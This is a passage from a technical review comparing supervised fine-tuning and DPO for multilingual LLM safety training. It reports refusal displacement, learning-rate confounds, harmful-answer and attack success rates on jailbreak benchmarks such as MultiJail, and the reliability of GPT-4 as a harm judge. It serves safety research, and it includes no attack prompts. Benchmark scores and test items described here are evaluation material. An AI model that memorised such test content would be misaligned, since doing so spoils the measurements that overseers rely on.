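For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that the preferred answer tends to lose probability when the model represents the two answers similarly, and they used this result to develop a similarity score for pairs. Pairs of refusals and pairs of harmful answers both tended to score high, and training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate.

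They tested three remedies:

| Training | Preferred answer's log probability, Gemma | Preferred answer's log probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all the models' own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| The same, with an SFT term added to the loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on pairs of one human-labelled refusal and one harmful answer | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
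| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

In the last row, the preferred answers lost a great deal of probability, yet the models refused more often, presumably because the probability went to other refusals. A falling log probability is therefore only a warning sign, and developers still have to check what the model writes. The 5% is only about 18 pairs, and keeping more than 15% of the data brought the problem back.

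The experiment probably exaggerates the risk in ordinary use. For each model, Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate at which training remained stable. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model, and theirs was 100 times the DPO rate in the Aya study. They also included no ordinary requests. However, they found displacement in the one-word experiments at much lower learning rates, including the one used in the Aya study.

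The result suggests that pairs of two good refusals in the Aya data may do harm as well as giving DPO little safety signal. If each of the two answering models gave safe answers to 80% of the prompts, and their failures were unrelated, both answers would be safe in 64% of the pairs. Aakanksha and colleagues still found fewer harmful answers after DPO than before any of this training, so their model did not collapse as Llama did. The low learning rate and the mostly ordinary training data may have helped. RefusEU, which pairs every refusal with an answer from a model modified to comply, is much closer to the human-labelled pairs that worked.

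### Later explanations and remedies

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer moves probability towards the model's most likely answer. The effect grows during DPO because training keeps making the rejected answers less likely. If the model's most likely answer to a harmful request is to comply, squeezing would make it more likely to comply.

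*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a measured example that resembles case B. In Pythia-410M, a small model trained on a well-known set of human preferences, the log probability of the preferred answers fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected answers by 26.35, while that of the most likely option rose by 5.85. The paper proposes weakening the downward push on a rejected answer once it is very improbable. *MaPPO* (2025) also softens this push, using prior knowledge about the answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

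Displacement also extends beyond the training examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log probability of the preferred answers fell on test data too.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that displacement is a normal part of learning. Preferred answers often start out among the reference model's most likely ones, so they must become less likely if training teaches the model to spread its probability over a wider range of good answers. This may well be true of general instruction following, where many different answers are good. But the squeezing effect concentrates probability, so the two accounts predict opposite changes. For safety training, the useful test is whether the answers that gain probability are refusals, and neither account settles this in advance.

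### Why DPO usually starts from an SFT model

The derivation of DPO assumes that the reference model generated the answers in the preference data. Rafailov and colleagues therefore recommend using the SFT model that generated them as the reference. If the answers came from elsewhere, they recommend first running SFT on the preferred answers to bring the reference model closer to the one that generated them.

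The Aya data fits the second situation, because two larger models wrote the answers. When DPO follows SFT, the smaller model first learns to write answers like the preferred ones, and DPO then trains it to favour better answers over worse ones. With DPO alone, the preferred answers may be so unlikely at the start that the model rarely writes anything similar. Training can then reduce the loss mainly by making the rejected answers less likely, which gives little control over what the model writes instead.

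SFT does not remove the risk of displacement. *MaPPO* describes a later argument by Rafailov and other researchers that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the preferred answers. If these answers are typical of what the reference model writes, then their average change in log probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

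KL divergence is never negative, so any movement away from the reference model makes the reference model's typical answers less likely on average. SFT on the preferred answers makes them more typical of the reference model, and so more subject to this effect. But displacement has other causes too, since Razin and colleagues also found it in models that had not undergone SFT.

Comparing SFT with DPO alone tests the effect of replacing one method with the other, while comparing SFT with DPO after SFT tests whether adding a second stage helps. In the second comparison, the DPO model has also had more training. Aakanksha and colleagues ran SFT until the loss stopped improving, so more SFT would probably have added little. They found that DPO alone did worse than DPO after SFT on both safety and general quality.

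### What a rejected answer can contribute

SFT trains the model only on the preferred answer. It can lower the rejected answer's probability only by raising the preferred answer's, and it may raise both if they share a style. A model trained by SFT to write long, friendly refusals may also become better at writing other long, friendly answers.

DPO directly lowers the probability of the rejected answer, and usually that of similar answers too. In the example of the filthy jokes, the model becomes less likely to tell the three obscene jokes in the data, and probably others like them. But the loss depends only on the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so an obscene joke in quite different words could become more likely without changing the loss.

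The preference pairs used in DPO also don't specify why an answer was rejected. If the obscene answer is longer and less polite than the preferred one, the model may learn to avoid length or rudeness instead of obscenity.

If the preferred and rejected answers start with the same words, those words cancel out of the DPO loss. Two refusals that both begin "I'm sorry, but I can't" therefore do not directly train the model to begin that way, and DPO learns only from the wording that follows. If a refusal is paired with an answer that begins "Sure", DPO learns from the first token onwards. SFT trains the model to produce the refusal's opening words in either case.

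*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs of similar answers may still contain useful information, even if a margin-based loss is the wrong way to extract it. Its alternative favours small changes to the model that raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one, which would rule out case B.

### The same loss in languages the model knows unequally well

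Neither loss has a term for language, but models start with very different probabilities in each language. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives the tokens of a 20-token refusal an average probability of 0.8 in English and 0.3 in Swahili. The SFT loss is about 4.5 in English and 24 in Swahili. SFT therefore pushes much harder on the Swahili answer, but much of that push may teach the model how to write Swahili more than when to refuse.

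The DPO loss starts at 0.693 in both languages because dividing by the reference model's probability removes the difference in fluency. DPO therefore trains mainly the choice between the two answers, but the division also leaves it with little ability to correct poor Swahili and no information about which language has the larger safety problem. *MPO* found that three models began with a much weaker preference for safe answers over harmful ones in Bengali and Swahili than in English, yet DPO gives pairs in all three languages the same initial weight.

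Displacement may also have different consequences in different languages. If a model is pushed away from a harmful Swahili answer, the probability could move to a Swahili refusal, an English refusal or nonsense. When both answers in every pair are in Swahili, the DPO data contains no English reply for the model to avoid. SFT at least raises the probability of Swahili text directly. This risk is plausible but untested, because no study has yet measured displacement language by language in safety training.

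The same objective can also train different behaviour in different languages when the data differ. In the general-purpose part of the Aya data, machine translations are usually the rejected answers in Spanish but more often the preferred ones in Hindi. DPO therefore trains the model away from translated style in Spanish and slightly towards it in Hindi. SFT trains the model to imitate the same preferred answers, but does not train it against the rejected ones. A difference between Spanish and Hindi after DPO may therefore come from how the preference pairs were built.

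### Training settings and fair comparison

For SFT, Aakanksha and colleagues used a learning rate of 3e-5 and do not report searching for a better one. For DPO, they tried learning rates of 5e-7 and 5e-8, each with β values of 0.1 and 0.5, and chose a learning rate of 5e-8 and a β of 0.1.

DPO normally needs a much lower learning rate than SFT, but 5e-8 is low even for DPO. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) all used higher rates. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) also used higher rates when training models with many combinations of learning rate and β.

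| Study | SFT learning rate | DPO learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aakanksha and colleagues | 3e-5 | 5e-8 |
| *Finding the Sweet Spot*, base models | 2e-5 | 3e-7 to 5e-7 |
| *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* | 6e-6 | 3e-7 to 1e-6 |
| *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* | 5e-6 | 1e-6 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, range tested at every model size | 3e-5 | 1e-6 to 4e-6 |
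| Razin and colleagues, refusal experiment | No SFT stage | 5e-6 |

These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the models, batch sizes and optimisers differ. Still, the Aya rate is at least six times lower than any of the others. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* found that DPO on Llama models got consistently worse as the rate fell from 1e-6 to 5e-7, so it didn't test lower rates on them. The lower rate did better in the Aya search, but that search tried only two values, so the best rate could lie below 5e-8 or between the two.

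Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO needs a lot of tuning, although Rafailov and colleagues presented it as needing little. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best settings beat the worst by 295 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. Adding DPO to SFT gained only 176 points. The worst DPO settings left the model below its SFT starting point, so a researcher who used poor settings could wrongly conclude that DPO can't improve the model.

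The best settings also depended on the model and the data. Among nine combinations of settings, the best one for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model. For the two largest models, the best combination on one preference dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback, the collection behind the Aya general-purpose data. Aakanksha and colleagues report one set of DPO settings for three data mixtures and two starting points, and it's unlikely to be the best for all six pairings.

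The small updates may have limited DPO alone the most, because it has to produce the whole improvement with them. DPO after SFT starts from a model that already writes good refusals, so the same updates may be enough.

DPO and SFT also differed in warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. The DPO warm-up lasted 150 updates, but one pass through the 100% safety mixture takes only 43. If training made a single pass, the learning rate never reached a third of its intended value, and the model received the equivalent of about six full-rate updates. A model trained on the 15% mixture would have received the equivalent of about 200. Comparisons of DPO across the mixtures could reflect this difference in effective training as well as the share of safety data. SFT didn't have this problem because its warm-up was a fixed share of the training run.

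DPO settings may matter less after a good SFT stage. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences between learning rates and between values of β when DPO started from a strong SFT model. But it tested a small model on deciding whether two sentences had the same meaning, a much simpler task than answering harmful requests in six languages. Mahadik and colleagues also started from SFT models and still found large differences, although they used English benchmarks that didn't measure safety and trained each combination only once.

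A wider search than the Aya study's four runs is practical. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a 15-run search that tries seven values of β, then four learning rates for each of the two best. Mahadik and colleagues found that scores after about 30% of training gave a useful ranking of the settings, so developers can stop most runs early. They also found that the loss on held-out data was a poor guide. A search for multilingual safety would have to compare rates of harmful responses, answer quality and language consistency in each language.

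The Aya experiments compare particular versions of SFT and DPO, neither of which was tuned thoroughly. A large difference that appears in every mixture and recurs in other studies probably reflects the methods themselves, but a difference of a percentage point or two could easily disappear or reverse with another learning rate.

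## How much each method reduces harmful answers

On the Aya data, SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO each reduced harmful answers by a little more than half, and the difference between them was too small to rank them. DPO alone reduced harmful answers by less than a third. Later studies of other models found SFT more effective in some cases and DPO alone in others, and much of that disagreement comes from differences in how the studies were set up.

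### The Aya experiment

Aakanksha and colleagues trained Aya 23 on all six languages together, so every test language was also a training language. Their main results use the 15% safety mixture and the translated test set. GPT-4 classified each answer as harmful or not, given the prompt.

| Training | Harmful rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | | |
| SFT on randomly chosen answers | 21.0% | 10.3 points | 33.0% |
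| SFT on preferred answers | 13.6% | 17.7 points | 56.6% |
| DPO alone | 22.4% | 9.0 points | 28.6% |
| DPO after SFT | 14.2% | 17.1 points | 54.7% |

The rates of harmful answers for SFT and for DPO after SFT differ by 0.6 percentage points. If the test had 887 prompts in each language, as the published rates suggest, the gap is about 32 answers out of 5,322. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap produced by chance) is roughly 0.7 points, so the result is compatible with no difference. On the prompts written by native speakers, SFT did better by 0.3 points on global harms and 0.1 on local ones.

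DPO alone clearly did worse than DPO after SFT. According to the paper's text, its harmful rate was 10.1 points higher for the 15% mixture and 8.2 points higher for the 100% mixture. But the published rates for the 15% mixture differ by 8.2 points, so the two figures are probably swapped in the text. Either gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The paper reports a gap of 9.6 points for the 0% mixture, even though that mixture contains no safety examples. SFT on ordinary requests must therefore have made the model safer by itself. The preferred answers in the general-purpose data may be more careful in tone than the starting model's own answers.

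For SFT, the benefit of training on preferred instead of random answers grew from 7.4 points in the 15% mixture to 12.2 points in the 100% mixture. SFT on random answers ended up at 21.0%, even though it used no preference labels and trained on the worse answer in about half of the pairs. DPO alone used both answers and the labels but ended up at 22.4%. It evidently learned very little from the preference data, which fits the suspicion that its learning rate was too low.

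### Results in each language

The translated test allows a fair comparison of languages because the prompts are the same.

| Language | No training | SFT | DPO alone | DPO after SFT | Relative reduction, SFT | Relative reduction, DPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.2% | 11.5% | 26.2% | 11.6% | 69% | 69% |
| Russian | 28.5% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 12.0% | 58% | 58% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 12.9% | 20.4% | 12.6% | 57% | 58% |
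| Spanish | 33.5% | 15.6% | 24.4% | 15.1% | 54% | 55% |
| French | 31.8% | 15.5% | 21.5% | 18.4% | 51% | 42% |
| Hindi | 26.9% | 14.2% | 20.7% | 15.5% | 47% | 43% |

Most of SFT's small lead comes from French, where DPO after SFT gave about 26 more harmful answers than SFT. Without French, the averages would be 13.2% for SFT and 13.4% for DPO after SFT.

DPO after SFT reduced harmful answers by at least 32% in every language that Aakanksha and colleagues tested. The smallest reductions were in French, at 32.1% on the native-written prompts and 42% on the translated prompts. In their introduction, they write that their techniques reduce harm by at least 37% across languages, but that minimum is too high for the native-written prompts and too low for the translated ones.

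Which languages improve most also depends on the test. DPO after SFT reduced harmful answers by 72.4% in Hindi and 79.0% in Arabic on the native-written prompts, compared with 43% and 58% on the translated ones. The researchers suggest that training helps most in languages that were scarce in the model's earlier training data. The results on the translated prompts don't support this, because English improved the most and Hindi was among the languages that improved least.

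Another possible explanation is that the training prompts were variants of native-written seeds, so a native-written Hindi test prompt resembles the Hindi training data more closely than one translated from English does. But this can't be the whole explanation either, since French improved less on native-written prompts than on translated ones.

### Human raters found about twice as much harm

To check GPT-4's judgements, the researchers paid native speakers to rate a sample of answers. The last column of the table below is estimated from the other three.

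| Training | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to humans | Agreement | Human-flagged answers that GPT-4 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% | 52% |
| SFT | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% | 64% |
| DPO alone | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% | 53% |
| DPO after SFT | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% | 60% |

Aakanksha and colleagues describe GPT-4's agreement with the human raters as high, but on the SFT model's answers it was 81.8%, and labelling every answer harmless would have given 74.4%. GPT-4 missed more than half of the answers that people considered harmful, and these misses made up nearly all of its errors.

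Human raters ranked the four models in the same order as GPT-4 did. By their ratings, SFT reduced harmful answers by 55%, DPO after SFT by 46% and DPO alone by 32%. They still considered a quarter of the answers harmful after SFT. GPT-4's ratings of the same kind of sample give a 64% reduction for SFT, because GPT-4 missed a larger share of the harmful answers after training than before. The remaining harm may be subtler and so harder for a judge model to recognise. GPT-4 is therefore more reliable for ranking the methods than for measuring harm.

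In the human ratings, SFT alone did 4.9 points better than SFT followed by DPO, a much wider gap than on the translated test. Whether the gap exceeds sampling error depends on how many answers the raters saw, which is unclear from the paper. It describes a sample of "100 global and local prompts" across six languages, which could mean 100 prompts per language (600 answers per model) or 100 of each type per language (1,200 answers per model).

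The published standard errors suggest that the human raters saw a sample of 600 answers rather than 1,200, assuming GPT-4's samples were the same size. GPT-4's scores are averages over ten random samples, with standard errors of 0.61, 0.46, 0.41 and 0.48 points for the four models in the order of the table. If each sample had 600 answers, chance alone would give about 0.60, 0.41, 0.54 and 0.45. With 1,200 answers, it would give about 0.42, 0.29, 0.38 and 0.32, which fits much worse.

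With 600 answers per model, the 95% confidence interval for SFT's lead runs from −0.2 to 10.0 points, so the lead falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. With 1,200 answers per model, the same lead would have an interval of 1.3 to 8.5 points and would meet that standard. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would give a more precise estimate, but the paper reports only totals.

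Another reason for caution is that GPT-4's ratings of the two models differ by 3.2 points in these samples, but by 0.6 points or less on the full test sets. The paper does not explain why. The human ratings lean towards SFT but are not conclusive.

For models trained on the full safety data, none of the overall figures shows less harm after SFT followed by DPO than after SFT alone. The paper still recommends adding DPO because it sacrificed almost no safety and had a higher win rate on ordinary prompts (71% compared with 67.4%). The study is therefore not evidence that DPO makes a multilingual model safer than SFT does.

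### Four more models

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* tested SFT and DPO on two Llama and two Qwen chat models. The training prompts came from XSafety in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and GPT-4o wrote the answers. Both methods used the same amount of data and the same search over learning rates and batch sizes. The test sets were MultiJail, with 315 prompts in each of ten languages, and 500 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF translated into the same languages.

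GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (meaningless or irrelevant). The ASR counts unsafe and invalid answers as failures. The table gives the published averages over all ten languages, then averages over the four training languages, which were calculated from the study's results for each language.

| Model and test | Before, all ten | SFT, all ten | DPO, all ten | Before, trained four | SFT, trained four | DPO, trained four |
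|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiJail | 21.21% | 8.48% | 8.44% | 9.7% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 15.82% | 5.24% | 8.62% | 7.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, MultiJail | 22.03% | 26.03% | 18.70% | 23.3% | 12.2% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 21.88% | 26.62% | 19.44% | 20.9% | 10.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B, MultiJail | 21.68% | 17.08% | 19.53% | 13.7% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
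| Qwen-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 22.08% | 19.00% | 18.90% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MultiJail | 20.26% | 15.59% | 14.13% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 19.70% | 15.32% | 14.12% | 13.4% | 6.9% | 6.7% |

Across all ten languages, DPO has the lower attack success rate (ASR) in six of the eight rows, although in two of those the difference is 0.1 points or less. On MultiJail, the two Llama-3 models differ by one answer out of 3,150. In the four training languages, SFT has the lower ASR in five of the eight rows, and its largest leads are bigger than any of DPO's.

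SFT roughly halved Llama-2-7B's average attack success rate (ASR) in the training languages but raised its average across all ten languages, because ASR rose sharply in some languages that were not in the training data. On MultiJail, it rose from 51% to 96% in Thai and from 32% to 95% in Swahili. With DPO, both the decreases and the increases were much smaller.

For Qwen-3-8B, the better method depends on the test even in the training languages, largely because of Bengali. SFT cut the Bengali ASR from 22.2% to 8.9% on MultiJail, but on PKU-SafeRLHF the rate rose from 21.8% to 22.6%. DPO reduced it to about 15% on both tests. Averaging the two tests would hide this difference, and a study that used only one would show a clear winner.

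The choice of judge mattered less. The study had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rescore the PKU-SafeRLHF answers for Llama-3 and Qwen-3. On Llama-3, SFT led DPO by 2.3 to 3.4 points according to all three judges. On Qwen-3, all three put DPO ahead, but by at most 0.7 points. However, SFT's good scores on Llama-3 came with a steep loss of general knowledge, so a developer would not want to release that model.

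The study also reports that human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels more than 97% of the time. This is much higher than the agreement in the Aya study, but the Aya study was a harder test for a judge. Its raters read answers in their own languages and covered models that still produced a good deal of harm. In this study, the reviewers read English machine translations, and the answers came from the study's own method rather than from SFT or DPO.

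### What Swahili does to the averages

Both Qwen models failed on nearly all Swahili prompts before and after training. On MultiJail, Qwen-3's Swahili ASR was 94.9% before training, 96.2% after SFT and 94.9% after DPO. Most of these failures were probably nonsensical answers rather than compliance with harmful requests.

The study separates invalid answers from unsafe ones only for its own training method. After that training, Qwen-3 still had a Swahili ASR of 63.8%, made up of 57.1 points of invalid answers and 6.7 points of unsafe ones. In one example, the untrained model also gave an invalid answer. It misread a question about selling a daughter for sex as one about paying for her wedding, then kept repeating the same few Swahili words. The split could be somewhat different for SFT and DPO, since the study's DPO example includes unsafe reasoning as well as poor Swahili.

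One language out of ten can contribute up to 10 points to an average, so Swahili accounts for 9.5 of Qwen-3's 21.7 points at the start. Neither method can reduce that part much without teaching the model to write Swahili. Leaving Swahili out gives a better idea of the effect in the other nine languages:

| Model, MultiJail | Before | SFT | DPO | Relative reduction, SFT | Relative reduction, DPO |
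|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, ten languages | 21.7% | 17.1% | 19.5% | 21% | 10% |
| Qwen-3-8B, without Swahili | 13.5% | 8.3% | 11.1% | 39% | 18% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ten languages | 20.3% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 23% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, without Swahili | 11.5% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 45% | 58% |

When Swahili is omitted, the order of the methods stays the same for each model, but both methods look about twice as effective. This is only a rough correction, because it also removes any truly harmful answers the model gave in Swahili. Separate rates for unsafe and invalid answers would be better.

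Swahili, which was not in the training data for either method, also accounts for almost all of SFT's lead over DPO for Llama-3 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The Swahili ASR was 65.2% before training, 33.6% after SFT and 68.2% after DPO. Across the other nine languages, ASR averaged 2.1% after SFT and 2.2% after DPO.

### SFT and DPO as baselines in other papers

Papers that propose new training methods usually include SFT and DPO as baselines, so they provide further comparisons. *MPO* trained three chat models on 100 harmful prompts in English and six other languages, or 700 preference pairs in total. Its tests include MultiJail and AdvBench-X, a translated set of harmful instructions. The paper also counts irrelevant answers as failures.

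| Model | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, SFT | MultiJail, DPO | AdvBench-X, before | AdvBench-X, SFT | AdvBench-X, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.91% | 22.28% | 14.65% | 20.86% | 8.31% | 5.40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.95% | 10.11% | 10.64% | 3.71% | 2.72% | 2.72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.62% | 35.24% | 36.03% | 25.26% | 23.48% | 23.89% |

On Llama-3.1, DPO reduced harmful answers much more than SFT did. This was also true on a third test, in which each prompt mixes several languages. The attack success rate there fell from 18.1% before training to 13.7% with SFT and 5.7% with DPO. On Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, neither method changed the attack success rate much, and the differences between the two methods on MultiJail are well within sampling error.

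The SFT baseline in *MPO* was probably at a disadvantage. The paper searched learning rates between 3e-7 and 1e-6 for all of its baselines. That range is normal for DPO, but the SFT rate in the Aya study was 30 times higher than the top of it. With 700 examples, batches of 8 and at most three passes, SFT also made fewer than 270 updates, all of them small.

The SFT and DPO figures for Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 in *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) match those in *MPO* to the second decimal place in every language that the papers share. The averages differ only because *Who Bridges Safety?* leaves out some of the languages. The two papers therefore report the same experiment for these baselines and are not separate evidence for DPO.

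Miao and colleagues report new supervised fine-tuning runs elsewhere in the paper. They trained on translated harmful prompts with safe answers for five passes at a learning rate of 5e-5. In one version they updated the whole model. In the other they used LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added parameters, here about 1% of the total.

| Model, MultiJail | Before | SFT, whole model | SFT, LoRA |
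|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.91% | 8.89% | 5.94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.93% | 8.70% | 2.54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.11% | 24.48% | 24.90% |

On Llama-3.1, both versions of SFT had rates well below the 14.65% that *MPO* reports for DPO. The training data also differed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the learning rate alone, but the result shows that SFT can reach a rate far below 22.28% on this model. It is unclear which languages were tested, because the paper lists twelve for this experiment but Llama-3.1's starting rate exactly matches the six-language average in *MPO*.

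### An earlier comparison with RLHF

Before DPO was common in this field, Shen and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF, the method that DPO simplifies. They started from the base Llama-2-7B, which had no instruction tuning. They trained it on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences, machine-translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. They then applied RLHF to the SFT model. They also tested Meta's Llama-2-chat for reference.

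| Training | High-resource harmful rate | Published reduction | Recalculated reduction | Low-resource harmful rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | | | 80.4% | |
| Multilingual SFT | 57.4% | 23.0 points | 20.0 points | 70.6% | 9.8 points |
| Multilingual RLHF after SFT | 66.0% | 14.4 points | 11.4 points | 78.0% | 2.4 points |
| Llama-2-chat | 35.6% | 44.8 points | 41.8 points | 57.0% | 23.4 points |

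Every published reduction for high-resource languages is 3 points too large. Each figure equals 80.4%, the starting rate for low-resource languages, minus the trained model's rate, which explains the error. Correcting it doesn't change the ranking. SFT reduced harmful answers more than RLHF in both groups of languages, and the RLHF stage undid a good part of SFT's reduction.

This harmful rate excludes irrelevant answers, and only 33.0% of the base model's answers in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource languages were relevant. Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of relevant answers gives a rough estimate of the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer. In low-resource languages, this was about 20% both before and after SFT, so the 9.8-point improvement in the harmful rate came entirely from additional safe answers.

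By the same estimate, Llama-2-chat gave harmful answers to about 32% of prompts in high-resource languages, more than the base model's 26%. It refused a much larger share of the requests it understood, but it also understood far more requests.

Results from newer models only partly support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that the bottleneck for low-resource languages lies in pretraining. In the self-distillation study, SFT and DPO with Bengali in the training data each lowered Llama-3's Bengali ASR on MultiJail from 14.0% to 1.6%. But in *MPO*, Llama-3.1's Swahili ASR on MultiJail stayed at 37% to 39% under both methods, although Swahili was in the training data. On AdvBench-X, Swahili ASR for the same two trained versions of Llama-3.1 fell from 49% to 17% and 18%.

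### Why the order changes between studies

The studies use "DPO" for both DPO after SFT and DPO alone. In the Aya study, the strong result came from DPO after SFT. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* and *MPO* appear to have started DPO directly from the chat model, so their results are for DPO alone. Results for DPO alone differ sharply between studies. It achieved half of SFT's relative reduction in harmful answers on Aya 23, about the same reduction as SFT on Llama-3 and nearly twice as much on Llama-3.1.

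This disagreement matches differences in the studies' learning rates. In the Aya study, the SFT rate was 600 times the DPO rate, and DPO alone did badly. *MPO* limited SFT to rates that suit DPO, and SFT did badly on Llama-3.1. The self-distillation study searched from 5e-7 to 2e-5 for both methods, a range with reasonable values for each, and its results were mixed. The three studies also differ in other ways, so they can't prove that the learning rate is responsible, but a developer should rule out that explanation before drawing conclusions about the objectives.

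The source of the answers also affects which method suits the data. Pairs in which both answers are safe, which are probably common in the Aya data, suit SFT better than DPO. In *MPO*, the model's own English refusals are of little use for SFT, but they contrast clearly with the harmful answers, which helps DPO. GPT-4o's paired answers in the self-distillation study are useful for both methods, since the safe answer is new to the model and the unsafe one is meant to be clearly different.

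How much a method can reduce harmful answers depends on the starting model. Gemma-2 failed on only 11% of MultiJail prompts before training, so even a good method could lower that rate by only a few points. Qwen2.5 failed far more often, but many of its failures in Swahili and Bengali were irrelevant answers, which safety training doesn't fix. Llama-3.1 had a high failure rate and could write all the languages reasonably well, so it was the model in *MPO* most likely to reveal a difference between the methods.

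The two papers report very different scores for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, even though both used the MultiJail prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. Before any training, its ASR in Bengali was 34.9% in the self-distillation study and 73.0% in *MPO*. In English it was 7.3% and 12.7%. *MPO* had GPT-4o translate each answer into English before classifying it, which may explain part of the gap, and the sampling settings may also have differed. The 38-point gap between the papers in Bengali is much larger than the difference between SFT and DPO within each paper, which is about 5 points.

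## Whether safety carries over to languages left out of training

Safety training in a few languages may also make a model safer in others, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. The Aya experiments can't measure it because Aakanksha and colleagues trained on all six of their test languages. Other studies have found a good deal of transfer, but the amount depends on the task, the model and the language of the training data.

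### English training and toxic text in 17 languages

The strongest positive result comes from Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English preference pairs. Each pair contained two continuations of the same opening text, a non-toxic one (preferred) and a toxic one (rejected).

They then tested the models in 17 languages on RTP-LX, a set of prompts that tend to lead models to write toxic text. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt, and an automatic scoring service rated their toxicity. The table gives the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

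| Model | Parameters trained | Before | After English DPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | All | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | All | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | Under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Llama-2, 7B | Under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% |
| Llama-3, 8B | Under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% |
| Aya 23, 8B | Under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% |

The larger models improved less, probably because of how they were trained rather than their size. To save memory, Li and colleagues trained them with QLoRA, a variant of LoRA, instead of updating the whole model. When they trained the smaller BLOOM model both ways, the QLoRA version stayed more toxic.

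Li and colleagues tried five learning rates on mGPT and found that higher ones removed more toxicity but made the text less fluent. For the main results they used 1e-5, 200 times the DPO rate in the Aya study, so English DPO could change these models much more than DPO could in the Aya experiments.

However, the task was continuing toxic text, which is a different problem from refusing harmful requests. A model can avoid toxic text just by choosing other words. One of the Spanish openings was a death threat against gay people. mGPT continued it with an insult before training and in the style of a news report afterwards, but neither continuation was a refusal. Clear, polite instructions for forging a passport would get a low toxicity score even though they are harmful. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious instructions transferred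 poorly.

### How English training can reach other languages

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation inside mGPT, in the layers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum of their contributions:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j f(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Here *x* is the model's internal state at a given token. Each neuron *j* has a key vector *k* that detects a pattern. If the state matches the pattern, the function *f* gives a large value, called the neuron's activation. The activation scales the neuron's value vector *v*, which makes certain words more likely to come next.

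Li and colleagues used only English data to search for toxic neurons. They first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise toxic comments from mGPT's internal state. They then ranked all 196,608 of mGPT's neurons by how closely their value vectors matched the probe and took the top 100. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English openings.

The 36 neurons are multilingual in two ways. Many of their value vectors promote words for the same idea in several languages. One, for example, promotes words about sex in English, Malay, Arabic and Russian. Their key vectors also respond to toxic openings in many languages. After English DPO, the neurons' activations fell in all of the languages, including Korean, because the languages share these neurons.

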